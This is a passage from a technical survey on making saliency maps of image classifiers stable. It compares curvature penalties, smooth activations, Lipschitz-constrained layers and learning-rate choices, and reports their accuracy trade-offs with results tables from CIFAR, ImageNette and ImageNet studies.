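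| IG-NORM | Size of the IG of the loss from an image to its neighbour | Around training images | Maps drawn from a fixed baseline |
| ART | Resemblance between gradient and image | Around training images | How far the map moves |
| AAT | Correlation between the displayed IG maps | Around training images | Maps of new images, change in the output |

Of the four, only AAT penalises the change a user would see, and only for the neighbours its search finds during training. The Lipschitz constraint is the only one that holds at every input, but the quantity it limits can stay fixed while the map flips. Guaranteeing stable gradient maps at every input would require a limit on curvature that is small relative to the gradient's length.

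## Can training limit curvature instead?

A saliency map changes as fast as the gradient does, so limiting curvature directly reduces the map's instability. A method can do this locally, by penalising the Hessian at each training image, or globally, by building the network from smooth layers whose combined curvature has a known limit.

### Penalising curvature at the training images

Wang and colleagues call an attribution map robust around an input if, within a stated distance $\delta$, the map changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. For the saliency map, this is a Lipschitz condition on the gradient. If the function is roughly quadratic near $x$, then

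$$\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\delta}\|\nabla f(x')-\nabla f(x)\|\;\le\;\delta\,\max_i|\xi_i|,$$

where the $\xi_i$ are the eigenvalues of the Hessian at $x$. Their method, Smooth Surface Regularization (SSR), therefore adds a multiple of the largest eigenvalue to the training loss.

Computing that eigenvalue directly is impractical. The Hessian for a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 rows and columns, and the second derivatives of a ReLU network's class scores are zero almost everywhere, which leaves gradient descent nothing to reduce. SSR instead uses the curvature that the cross-entropy loss adds on top of the scores:

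$$\tilde H=W\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top\big)W^\top.$$

The columns of $W$ are the gradients of the class scores, and $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities. If we write the middle matrix as $MM^\top$ and set $B=WM$, then $\tilde H=BB^\top$ has the same nonzero eigenvalues as $B^\top B$, which is only $10\times10$ for ten classes.

This shortcut ignores the corners inside the network, where the gradient of a class score jumps. With two classes, whose scores have gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$, the largest eigenvalue is $p_1p_2\|g_1-g_2\|^2$. SSR then penalizes the length of the gradient of the score difference, weighted by the network's uncertainty. If $\|g_1-g_2\|=10$ and the network is 90% confident, the eigenvalue is 9. Adding a constant to one score to raise the confidence to 99% cuts the eigenvalue to about 1 without changing the gradient of either score. SSR also penalizes a linear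 model, although its saliency map never changes.

SSR may still help in practice, because in the experiments of Srinivas and colleagues, shorter gradients tended to come with lower normalised curvature. Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked 500 images at four strengths, from 2 to 16 intensity levels per pixel. The table shows averages over the four strengths for an attack on the top 20 pixels, using gradient maps multiplied by the input.

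| Training | Top-20 intersection, gradient | Top-20 intersection, IG | Cosine similarity, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17% | 28% | 0.77 |
| SSR | 23% | 35% | 0.85 |
| Adversarial | 14% | 34% | 0.82 |
| IG-NORM | 52% | 66% | 0.96 |

IG-NORM was by far the most stable, but its training accuracy was only 49.5%, compared with 81.2% for SSR and 82.9% for adversarial training. It also took 0.44 hours per epoch, compared with 0.18 for SSR and 0.24 for adversarial training. Tripling the weight of the SSR penalty lowered training accuracy after 25 epochs from 81% to 62%.

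SSR lost its small lead over adversarial training under another attack, keeping 39% of IG's top 20 pixels while adversarial training kept 56%. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) used this attack in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* to turn a heatmap into an image of the sentence "this explanation was manipulated" while the network's output stayed nearly constant. The adversarial baseline was also weak, because its training perturbations had a total length of 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 255. Wang and colleagues note that adversarial training did much better with pixels scaled from 0 to 1.

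For users who cannot retrain, they suggest smoothing the map instead. They prove that SmoothGrad's map changes at a rate of at most $2F/\sigma^2$, where $F$ is the largest absolute value of the output and $\sigma$ is the noise level. This bound holds without a limit on the network's slope, but it is much weaker than the earlier bound of $0.80\,L/\sigma$, which requires one. With $\sigma=0.1$, the new bound is 200 for an output between 0 and 1, while the earlier one is 8 for a 1-Lipschitz network.

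They also propose Uniform Gradient, which averages gradients over uniform instead of Gaussian noise. On ImageNet with an ordinary ResNet-50, the attack left 24% of the top 1,000 pixels in place for the gradient, 35% for IG, 46% for SmoothGrad and 51% for Uniform Gradient. On CIFAR-10, Uniform Gradient kept 98% of its top 20 pixels, but its cosine similarity was barely better than the plain gradient's. Like SmoothGrad, it explains a smoothed version of the model, not the model itself.

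### Smoother activations and smaller weights

A penalty at the training images gives no limit elsewhere. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, derived a global limit from the weights and activations. For a fully connected network with $L$ layers, whose activation has first derivative at most $a$ and second derivative at most $b$, they prove

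$$\|H\|_F\;\le\;b\sum_{m=1}^{L}a^{L+m-2}\Big(\prod_{l\le m}\|W_l\|_F^2\Big)\Big(\prod_{l>m}\|W_l\|_F\Big).$$

The Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If the Hessian's Frobenius norm is bounded along a path between two inputs, integrating the Hessian along that path shows that the saliency map changes by at most the bound times the path's length.

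The formula suggests two ways to limit curvature. The first is weight decay, a standard technique that reduces the norms by shrinking all weights slightly at every update. The second is to replace ReLU, which has no finite second derivative at its corner, with softplus, $\frac1\beta\log(1+e^{\beta x})$, which makes $b=\beta/4$. A smaller $\beta$ gives a gentler curve. Dombrowski and colleagues train with softplus from the start, whereas an earlier method switched to it only when computing the explanation.

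They add a direct penalty on the Hessian $H$ as a third remedy. Computing exactly $\|H\|_F^2$, the sum of the squared entries of $H$, would take one backward pass per input value, so they estimate it. They draw a random vector $v$ with independent standard normal entries and compute $\|Hv\|^2$, whose average is exactly $\|H\|_F^2$. This takes one extra backward pass per random vector. For example, if $H=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$, then $Hv$ is $v$ with its entries swapped, so the average of $\|Hv\|^2$ is 2, which equals $\|H\|_F^2$.

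They trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the pixel range. The table shows the average correlation between the maps before and after adding the noise.

| Attribution method | Ordinary ReLU network | All three remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Gradient × input | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.53 | 0.82 |
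| Guided backpropagation | 0.78 | 0.94 |

Each remedy also helped on its own. Moderate weight decay and softplus with $\beta$ of 5 or 10 caused little or no loss of accuracy. Weight decay actually improved accuracy, since the best network reached 88% and no network trained without weight decay exceeded 86.5%. Shrinking the gradients cannot explain the improvement in correlation, because correlation ignores scale. But the perturbations were random, so the results do not show how these networks would respond to a deliberate attack.

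The bound is far too loose to guarantee stability. A $100\times100$ orthogonal matrix doesn't stretch any vector, but its Frobenius norm is 10. For ten layers with that norm and $a=1$, the sum is about $10^{20}$. Spectral norms, which Lipschitz constraints control, give a much smaller bound.

### Why unit-norm layers turn a product into a sum

Let a layer $g$ feed into a layer $f$. Write $K$ for a layer's Lipschitz constant and $C$ for the Lipschitz constant of its derivative. Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, prove that

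$$C_{f\circ g}\;\le\;K_f\,C_g+K_g^2\,C_f.$$

By the chain rule, the derivative of $f(g(x))$ is the derivative of $f$ times the derivative of $g$. If only $g$'s derivative changes, $f$'s derivative multiplies the change by at most $K_f$. If $f$'s derivative changes, the bound includes $K_g$ twice, because $g$ stretches the step by up to $K_g$ before it reaches $f$, and $g$'s derivative then multiplies the resulting change by up to $K_g$. For example, $f(u)=u^2/2$ has second derivative 1. With $g(x)=3x$, $f(g(x))=9x^2/2$, whose second derivative is $3^2=9$.

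Applying this rule layer by layer gives a bound for the whole network. If each of 50 layers has constant $K=1.1$ and curvature $c$, the bound is about $124{,}000\,c$. With $K=1$, every multiplier is 1 and the bound is $50c$. Spectral and orthogonality constraints thus help to stabilise the gradient by stopping each layer from amplifying the curvature of the others.

The constraints do not limit the terms in the sum. For an orthogonal matrix followed by softplus, $c$ is at most $\beta/4$, so the sum over 50 such layers is at most $12.5\beta$. For an orthogonal matrix followed by ReLU or GroupSort, $c$ is infinite because the derivative jumps, and one such layer makes the whole bound infinite. This is why the explanation of the maximum function could flip even with orthogonal weights.

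### Normalised curvature

Because rescaling the output also rescales the Hessian, Srinivas and colleagues work with normalised curvature,

$$\mathcal C_f(x)=\frac{\|\nabla^2f(x)\|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|+\epsilon},$$

where $\|\nabla^2f\|$ is the spectral norm of the Hessian and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If $\mathcal C_f$ is at most $\kappa$ in the region around $x$, then a step of length $r$ changes the gradient, relative to its original length, by at most

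$$\frac{\|\nabla f(x')-\nabla f(x)\|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|}\;\le\;r\kappa\,e^{r\kappa}.$$

The exponential factor accounts for the gradient growing longer along the way. For very small steps, the limit is close to $r\kappa$. On CIFAR-100, the ordinary network's average normalised curvature of 271 implies a relative change of up to about 27% for a typical image over a distance of 0.001, compared with up to about 7% for the low-curvature network, whose average is 70.

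For a chain of functions with one input and one output each, the layers combine neatly. With two functions,

$$\frac{f''}{f'}=\frac{f_1''}{f_1'}+\frac{f_2''}{f_2'}\,f_1',$$

so each layer's normalised curvature enters the sum multiplied by the slopes of the layers before it. Srinivas and colleagues state a similar theorem for real networks:

$$\mathcal C_f\;\le\;\sum_i n_i\,\max\mathcal C_{f_i}\prod_{j<i}K_j.$$

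Here $n_i$ is the number of units in layer $i$. (The printed theorem runs the product one layer further than the proof does.)

This theorem is false for layers with more than one unit. A counterexample is $f(x)=s(x)+s(-x)$, a smooth version of $|x|$, where $s$ is softplus. At $x=0$ the slopes of the two units cancel, so the gradient is zero, but their second derivatives add up to $\beta/2$. Only the small constant $\epsilon$ therefore limits the normalised curvature there, while the theorem bounds it by about $2.8\beta$. The proof bounds the curvature by a product in which the two units' contributions cancel, but their contributions to the Hessian do not cancel.

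The gradient of $|x|$ changes from negative to positive across the valley, and smoothing the corner cannot prevent this change of sign. The direction of the gradient is unstable near any smooth peak or valley in a class score, so no design can keep the displayed gradient map stable at every input unless it rules out such points. A network can, however, have a global limit on its Hessian, which guarantees stability at each input where the gradient is large enough.

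### How low-curvature networks work

The correct bound also falls when activations are smoother and layers have smaller norms, so the theorem's error does not undermine the training method. Srinivas and colleagues change three parts of a standard convolutional network.

They replace ReLU with centred softplus,

$$s_0(x)=\frac1\beta\log\frac{1+e^{\beta x}}{2}.$$

Ordinary softplus equals $\log 2/\beta$ at zero, which is 6.9 for $\beta=0.1$, and applying it ten times in a row raises this to 24. Centred softplus equals zero at zero for every $\beta$, so stacking it doesn't cause this drift. It approaches ReLU as $\beta$ grows and the straight line $x/2$ as $\beta$ shrinks. Each layer has its own $\beta$, learned during training.

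Spectral normalisation gives each convolutional and fully connected layer a norm of one. Batch normalisation needs separate treatment because it divides each channel by its standard deviation, so it multiplies a channel with a standard deviation of 0.01 by 100. Forcing this layer's norm down to one made training fail, so the method instead caps the norm at a learned value $\gamma\ge1$.

The training loss then includes the penalty

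$$\lambda_\beta\sum_i\beta_i+\lambda_\gamma\sum_j\log\gamma_j.$$

This penalty is a stand-in for the bound, which would multiply the $\gamma$ values together and weight each $\beta$ by the product of the norms before it. They chose the sum because the product grows exponentially and makes training unstable. The penalty can therefore be small even when the bound is huge. For example, twenty batch-normalisation layers with $\gamma=2$ add only 13.9 to the second sum, but the product of their norms is about a million. The penalty also ignores residual connections, each of which can double a block's Lipschitz constant.

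### What low-curvature training achieved

The table below adds more methods and measures to Srinivas and colleagues' ResNet-18 results on CIFAR-100. CURE, an earlier method by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, penalises an estimate of the Hessian computed by comparing gradients at two nearby points. The prediction attack searches for a perturbation of length 0.1 that causes a misclassification.

| Training | Normalised curvature | Hessian norm | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under prediction attack | Seconds per epoch |
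|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 271 | 6,062 | 77.4% | 37.6% | 100 |
| Softplus and weight decay | 70 | 1,053 | 77.4% | 38.0% | 100 |
| Low-curvature | 70 | 1,144 | 77.3% | 39.7% | 160 |
| Gradient-length penalty | 89 | 777 | 77.2% | 61.1% | 270 |
| Low-curvature and gradient-length penalty | 25 | 154 | 77.3% | 63.4% | 350 |
| CURE | 116 | 979 | 76.5% | 61.3% | 500 |
| Adversarial | 64 | 501 | 77.0% | 64.7% | 500 |

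Softplus with weight decay, a simpler method from Dombrowski and colleagues, matched low-curvature training on curvature and clean accuracy without slowing training. Neither method made predictions much more robust, since robustness depends on the gradient's length as well as its rate of change. Adding a penalty on the gradient's length brought accuracy under attack close to that of adversarial training and gave the lowest curvature of all.

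The reductions were smaller on another architecture, VGG-11. On CIFAR-100, low-curvature training lowered its normalised curvature from 86 to 41, and adding the gradient-length penalty lowered it to 24.

The gradients also became more stable. When Srinivas and colleagues added random noise of length 0.001 to 0.1, the relative change in the gradient was about ten times smaller with the combined method than with ordinary training. This fits the fall in curvature from 271 to 25. They measured gradients of the loss and did not run an attribution attack, so the result is better evidence for the theory than for how much a displayed heatmap would move under attack.

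Even when a saliency map changes slowly, its top features can change order if their scores are nearly tied. To address this, *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) trains networks to widen the gaps between feature scores, and one version of its method does so without a curvature term.

An ablation, which tests the components one at a time, gives the clearest evidence on whether layer constraints are responsible.

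| Change to the ordinary ResNet-18 | Normalised curvature | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 271 | 77.4% |
| Spectral normalisation of convolutions only | 359 | 77.6% |
| Capped batch normalisation only | 66 | 77.3% |
| Centred softplus only | 57 | 77.3% |
| All three, with penalties | 70 | 77.3% |

Spectral normalisation alone did not lower curvature, probably because the unconstrained batch-normalisation layers could restore the lost scale. It also required the most computation of any component. This shows that constraining only some layers can fail to lower curvature, but a full Lipschitz constraint, which would also cover batch normalisation, was not tested.

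A penalty on the loss gradient or the Hessian that acts only at training images may be small during training but still large on new images. In the ordinary network, the norms of both were more than ten times as large on test images as on training images. Normalised curvature differed by only about 3% between the two sets.

### Is the bound small enough to use?

The layerwise bound is a useful guarantee only if it is small at the distances an attacker can reach. In a favourable case, with 17 layers of orthogonal weights and softplus activations with $\beta=10$, followed by a linear output with norm one, the bound on the Hessian is $17\times10/4=42.5$. Any two gradients of a 1-Lipschitz network differ by at most 2, so this bound adds information only for steps shorter than $2/42.5\approx0.05$. An attack that shifts every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 intensity levels covers a distance of 1.74.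 For the bound to add information at that distance, $\beta$ would have to be below 0.27, where softplus is much closer to a straight line. Dombrowski and colleagues saw accuracy begin to fall once $\beta$ was below 5, though the right value depends on the scale of each layer's inputs.

Penalising the curvature bound directly during training can make it much tighter. In *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, Singla and Feizi (2020) derived the first provable curvature bound for deep networks and used it to certify predictions on MNIST. For three- and four-layer networks trained normally, the bound was too large to certify any predictions. Adding it to the training loss raised the certified shares to 88% and 90%, respectively, and lowered clean accuracy by about one percentage point. Singla and Feizi expect the bound to remain loose in very deep networks because it multiplies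 layer norms.

Entesari and colleagues extended the approach to convolutional and residual networks. In one of their designs, they used 1-Lipschitz layers, which reduce the bound to a sum. Their CIFAR-10 networks had at most 4 million parameters, and penalising the bound lowered the clean accuracy of one of them, a convolutional network, from 80% to 61%. Neither group tested explanations, although a bound on the gradient's rate of change applies directly to saliency maps.

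More recent work lowers curvature without proving a useful limit on it. Poschl (2025), in *The Curvature Rate λ*, penalises how quickly successive derivatives of the network grow, but tests the method only on MNIST and a two-dimensional toy dataset. Using ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, Mehrpanah and colleagues find that larger learning rates can lower curvature with little downside, whereas explicit penalties make training about four times slower. They also point out that vision transformers already use a smooth activation, so replacing ReLU, the easiest remedy for convolutional networks, offers them no obvious benefit.

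## How much accuracy does each approach cost?

The drop in clean accuracy varies within each approach. Among methods that train for robust attributions, IG-NORM lost one or two points on Flower and AAT lost sixteen on CIFAR-10. OTNNs, which use global Lipschitz constraints, lost nothing measurable on Fashion-MNIST but about eight points on ImageNet. With penalties, the apparent drop depends heavily on how well the ordinary network in the comparison was trained, and with constraints it depends on how large a margin the loss function rewards.

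### Seven ways to train the same network

Mehrpanah and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, from scratch on ImageNette in seven ways and ran the same attribution attack on every trained model. The attack takes ten steps to rotate the gradient map as far as possible, with a small penalty for changing the network's output. The maps explain the log-probability of the predicted class instead of its raw score. Sensitivity in the table is the angular distance between the maps before and after the attack, averaged over 500 images. A value of 0.61 is an angle of about 36 degrees, and 0.10 is about 6 degrees.

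| Training | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 sensitivity | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ViT-B/16 sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Smoother activation from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Smoother activation swapped in after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |
| Penalty on gradient length | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
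| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79% | 0.30 | 66% | 0.10 |
| Larger learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |

Sharpness-aware minimisation raises the loss before each update by perturbing the weights rather than the image. The method in the fourth row is called "explicit curvature regularization" in the original, but it penalises the squared length of the input gradient, not curvature. The penalty made training about four times slower.

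On ResNet-50, the gradient penalty cut sensitivity by more than 80% and raised accuracy by seven points. A larger learning rate did almost as well without adding computation per training step. The angular distance used to measure sensitivity ignores scale, so shorter gradients alone cannot explain either result. The vision transformer's attribution maps were already fairly stable, so every method had less room to improve them.

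The accuracy gain probably reflects a weak baseline more than a general benefit of the penalty. Mehrpanah and colleagues' ordinary network reached only 77%, compared with 96.3% for Bhusal and colleagues' on the same dataset. Mehrpanah and colleagues used no weight decay, stopped training at a set loss, and chose a low base learning rate because several of the methods diverged at higher ones. The gradient penalty may have supplied regularisation that the baseline lacked. When Srinivas and colleagues added a similar penalty to a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, accuracy stayed within 0.2 points of the ordinary network's. It is safer to conclude that a gradient penalty can preserve accuracy than that it normally improves it.

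The adversarial training in this comparison was also very mild. On ResNet-50, its perturbations had a radius of 0.0001, while the attribution attack had a radius of 1. Bhusal and colleagues used stronger perturbations on ImageNette, and accuracy fell by 25 points, so the 78% in the table doesn't show how much adversarial training usually reduces accuracy.

### Did the attack find the worst case?

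Mehrpanah and colleagues also measured how far the maps moved under random perturbations. For the ResNet-50 with the larger learning rate, the average was 0.15, compared with 0.10 under the deliberate attack. For the gradient-penalised network, the figures were 0.15 and 0.11. A worst-case attack should move the maps at least as far as random perturbations of the same size, so unless the random ones were larger, the attack probably failed to find the worst case on these networks.

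One possible reason is how each study handled ReLU. Ghorbani and colleagues replaced it with a smooth approximation during their search. Mehrpanah and colleagues kept ReLU and relied on the log-probability, which has nonzero second derivatives even in a ReLU network. But those derivatives come only from the changing class probabilities and miss the abrupt gradient changes where ReLUs switch on or off. Smaller gradients also shrink these second derivatives, which could make a penalised network look more stable than it is.

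The estimated benefit is smaller under random perturbations. Sensitivity was 0.23 with ordinary training and 0.15 with either the gradient penalty or the larger learning rate, a reduction of about a third.

The ranking also depends on the attribution method and the dataset. For attacked IG maps on ResNet-50, adversarial training lowered sensitivity from an already low 0.10 to 0.04, the larger learning rate lowered it to 0.05, and the gradient penalty lowered it to 0.08. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the gradient penalty raised the sensitivity of gradient maps from 0.35 to 0.57, while the larger learning rate lowered it to 0.24 and adversarial training to 0.18.

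### Why a larger learning rate helps

Suppose the loss near a minimum is $\lambda w^2/2$, where $w$ is a weight's distance from the minimum and $\lambda$ is the curvature. A gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\lambda w=(1-\eta\lambda)w.$$

The weight approaches the minimum only if the curvature $\lambda$ is below $2/\eta$. With $\eta=0.005$, the base rate for ResNet-50, training can settle wherever the curvature is below 400. With the larger rate, $\eta=0.5$, the limit is 4. At a curvature of 10, each step would multiply the weight's distance from the minimum by $-4$, and the weight would leave the valley. A large learning rate therefore favours flat minima, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss.

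Attributions depend on changes to the input, not the weights, but the first layer links the two. Let it compute $Wx$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the output $F$ with respect to that product. The gradient with respect to the weights is $gx^\top$, whose length is $\|g\|\|x\|$. The gradient with respect to the input is $W^\top g$, whose length is at most $\|W\|\|g\|$. Combining these gives

$$\|\nabla_xF\|\;\le\;\frac{\|W\|}{\|x\|}\,\|\nabla_WF\|.$$

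If changing the weights has little effect on the output, changing the input must also have little effect, provided the weights have not grown. Mehrpanah and colleagues use an inequality of this kind that covers every layer. They assume that the factor linking the weight gradient and the input gradient does not get less favourable as the learning rate rises, and they checked this assumption on a three-layer MNIST network.

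This explains shorter gradients better than steadier ones. The proof gets from gradient length to curvature by dropping the second derivatives of the class scores, as SSR does, and keeping only the curvature from the class probabilities. The stated reason is that the dropped part almost vanishes when the network is confident, but the remaining part almost vanishes then too. Mehrpanah and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which the remaining part dominates, so the approximation may still be good in practice.

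Training diverges if the learning rate is too high. The vision transformer diverged when all its weights shared one large rate, so its final classification layer needed a rate ten times lower than the rest. All of these networks were trained from scratch, and a user who starts from a pretrained network cannot choose the learning rate used to train it. The accuracy comparison covers only ten classes, and Mehrpanah and colleagues leave full ImageNet and pretrained transformers to future work.

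### A constraint need not cost accuracy

Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) argue in *Pay attention to your loss* that 1-Lipschitz networks can represent complicated decision boundaries, contrary to a common objection. Dividing all of an ordinary network's scores by a large enough constant makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing any prediction. The constraint therefore limits how steeply the scores change, but not the shape of the boundary between classes.

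One experiment tested whether 1-Lipschitz networks can fit arbitrary labels by training them on CIFAR-100 images with random labels, which a network can only memorise. A 1-Lipschitz network with three dense layers reached 99.96% training accuracy. In a similar run with a transport loss of the kind used for OTNNs, the network also classified 91% of the training images robustly at a radius of 36/255, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Accuracy on new images was 1%, as expected for random labels over 100 classes.

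So why do constrained networks often score lower? Béthune and colleagues blame the loss. For two classes, they write the cross-entropy loss as

$$\ell_\tau=-\log\sigma\big(\tau\,y f(x)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, $y$ is $1$ or $-1$, and $\tau$ is a temperature that most software sets to 1. An ordinary network can lower this loss by scaling up its scores, so the value of $\tau$ hardly matters. On MNIST, the largest spectral norm in an ordinary network grew fivefold over 25 epochs while accuracy stayed around 99%. A 1-Lipschitz network cannot do this.

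If two images from opposite classes are a distance of 1 apart, a 1-Lipschitz network can give them scores that differ by at most 1, such as 0.5 and $-0.5$. At $\tau=1$, these scores give the correct class a probability of only 62%. The loss gradient with respect to the score is just 1.6 times as large for a misclassified image with a score of 0.5 for the wrong class as for a correctly classified image with a score of 0.5. Much of training therefore goes toward enlarging the margins of images that are already classified correctly. At $\tau=8$ the ratio is 55, and training concentrates on the misclassified images.

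As $\tau$ approaches zero, the loss becomes the transport term of the OTNN loss, which rewards only the gap between the two classes' average scores. Béthune and colleagues prove that this term alone can produce a classifier barely better than guessing, even when the classes don't overlap, so the OTNN loss also needs a penalty on small margins. The weight of that penalty controls the tradeoff between robustness and accuracy, much as $\tau$ does here.

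The table gives their results for one small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, trained without data augmentation. Only $\tau$ changes between rows. Certified robust accuracy is the share of images that are correctly classified and whose predicted class provably cannot change within the radius.

| $\tau$ | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 | Accuracy under attack at 108/255 |
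|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 62.8% | 30.8% | 2.0% | 38.8% |
| 4 | 62.1% | 42.9% | 13.1% | 44.3% |
| 2 | 56.8% | 44.6% | 23.1% | 45.7% |
| 1 | 51.0% | 43.3% | 29.3% | 40.4% |
| 0.5 | 45.0% | 39.8% | 30.4% | 36.9% |
| 0.25 | 40.6% | 37.0% | 29.7% | 35.1% |

Clean accuracy varies by 22 points for the same architecture under the same constraint. The trade-off between clean and certified accuracy also varies. Lowering the temperature from 8 to 4 reduces clean accuracy by less than one point and raises certified accuracy at the larger radius from 2% to 13%, whereas lowering it from 0.5 to 0.25 reduces clean accuracy by four points and gains nothing. The last column changes much less than the certified figures, so a low temperature mainly tightens the certificates and does far less for the network's actual resistance to attack.

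With data augmentation and a loss tuned for accuracy, an even smaller 1-Lipschitz network reached 88.2% on CIFAR-10.

### The margin as a second dial

Losses for 1-Lipschitz networks often subtract an offset $m$ from the score of the true class before computing the cross-entropy. Brau and colleagues give $m=\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$ as a typical choice for a target radius $\varepsilon$, which equals the margin needed to certify that radius. Suppose the true class leads its nearest rival by 0.5. For a radius of 36/255, the offset is 0.20, and the true class still leads by 0.30 after the subtraction. For 108/255, the offset is 0.60, so the true class trails by 0.10 and the loss treats the image as misclassified. A larger target radius therefore shifts training away from real mistakes and towards correct predictions with small margins.

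Published temperatures are easy to misread. Brau and colleagues divide the scores by the temperature, whereas Béthune and colleagues multiply by it, so a high temperature favours large certificates in the first convention and clean accuracy in the second. The pixel scale also matters, because a network that is 1-Lipschitz for pixel values from 0 to 256 may change 256 times as fast when the same pixels are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. This has the same effect as multiplying $\tau$ by 256.

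### Different layers on CIFAR-10

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, collected results for earlier Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10, all without generated training images.

| Network | How it controls the Lipschitz constant | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | Cayley transform | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
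| SOC | Matrix exponential | 76.3% | 62.6% | 48.7% | 36.0% |
| LOT | Division by a matrix square root | 77.1% | 64.3% | 49.5% | 36.3% |
| CPL | Residual layer with a scaled ReLU term | 78.5% | 64.4% | 48.0% | 33.0% |
| AOL | Column rescaling that keeps the norm at or below one | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| SLL | Residual layer with rescaling like AOL's | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| LiResNet | Penalty on an estimated constant | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
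| BRONet | Reflection matrices | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |

AOL has the lowest clean accuracy, ten percentage points below BRONet's, but its certified accuracy at the largest radius is six or seven points higher than BRONet's. At a radius of 72/255, the two networks have nearly equal certified accuracy. Which network is better therefore depends on the radius a user needs.

The networks also differ in size and in how they were trained, so these differences may not be due to the layers alone. Brau and colleagues report that AOL was introduced with a temperature added to the loss to raise certified accuracy at large radii. AOL's position in the table may be due as much to that loss as to its column rescaling.

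A second set of results from Hu and colleagues supports this suspicion. It covers seven ways of controlling the Lipschitz constant, not including AOL, in networks of similar size (59 to 83 million parameters), all trained with extra images from a diffusion model. Clean accuracy ranges only from 85.4% to 87.2%, and certified accuracy at 108/255 from 52.2% to 54.5%. Six of these methods also appear in the table above, where their clean accuracy spans 8 points and their certified accuracy 15.

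The extra images also improved both clean and certified accuracy. With 68 million parameters in both cases, BRONet's clean accuracy rose from 81.6% to 87.2% and its certified accuracy at 108/255 rose from 42.5% to 54.5%. Part of the accuracy loss that appears to come from a constraint is therefore due to a shortage of data. However, each additional image helps less as the training set grows. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about five points of certified accuracy.

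### Why ImageNet accuracies don't line up

Hu and colleagues trained their largest network on ImageNet twice, once for a certified radius of 1 and once for 36/255. With a radius of 1, its clean accuracy was 41.0% and its certified accuracy was 22.4%. With 36/255, these rose to 57.0% and 41.2%. LiResNet's clean accuracy was 18.8% for a radius of 1 and 45.6% for 36/255. Because the target radius affects clean accuracy this much, comparing the clean accuracies of designs trained for different radii can mislead.

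The same caution applies to the 67% and 70% that OTNNs reached on ImageNet. Those figures are higher than LipNeXt's, but they come from a different loss with a different margin, so they do not show that spectral normalisation and Björck orthogonalisation reduce accuracy less than LipNeXt's layers do. A useful comparison requires the margin, temperature and pixel scale, or certified accuracy at the same radius.

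Béthune and colleagues recommend training models with each method at several settings of its loss, then comparing the whole trade-off curves between accuracy and robustness. One method beats another only if it is more robust at the same accuracy.

### What accuracy buys for explanations

These curves measure robust predictions, and the curve for explanations may be different. In theory, a classifier can have the counterfactual property of an ideal OTNN and still reach the highest possible accuracy. Béthune and colleagues consider a function that scores each input by its distance from the best possible classifier's decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. This function is 1-Lipschitz and as accurate as that classifier, and its gradient has the same counterfactual meaning.

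Nobody can construct this function directly, because the best boundary is unknown. Its explanation can also reverse abruptly. For example, on a line with boundary points at 0 and 2, the score between them is the smaller of $x$ and $2-x$, so the slope jumps from 1 to $-1$ at $x=1$. So even the best trade-off between accuracy and certified predictions would not guarantee a stable attribution map.

None of the studies discussed so far runs the same attribution attack on both a Lipschitz-constrained network and one trained with an attribution penalty. Mehrpanah and colleagues did not include a Lipschitz-constrained network among their seven methods. Serrurier and colleagues compared the stability of OTNNs only with that of ordinary networks, and Chen, Singh, Ivankay and their colleagues did not attack any constrained networks.

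The comparison between the two approaches therefore rests on separate papers with different datasets, architectures and perturbations. AAT reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 but made the maps more stable. On the same dataset, AOL gave certified predictions with low clean accuracy, and the stability of its maps is unknown. The two losses of accuracy aren't directly comparable because they came with different benefits.

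## What happens to each approach in deep networks?

If fifty layers each have a spectral norm of 1.5, the product bound on the network's Lipschitz constant is $1.5^{50}$, or about $6\times10^8$. The true constant may be far smaller, because the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose the layers alternate between $\begin{pmatrix}1.5&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}$ and $\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0&1.5\end{pmatrix}$. Every layer has norm 1.5, but each pair of layers multiplies both coordinates by 0.75. Fifty layers therefore have a true constant of $0.75^{25}$, about 0.0008, and the bound is too large by a factor of nearly a trillion.

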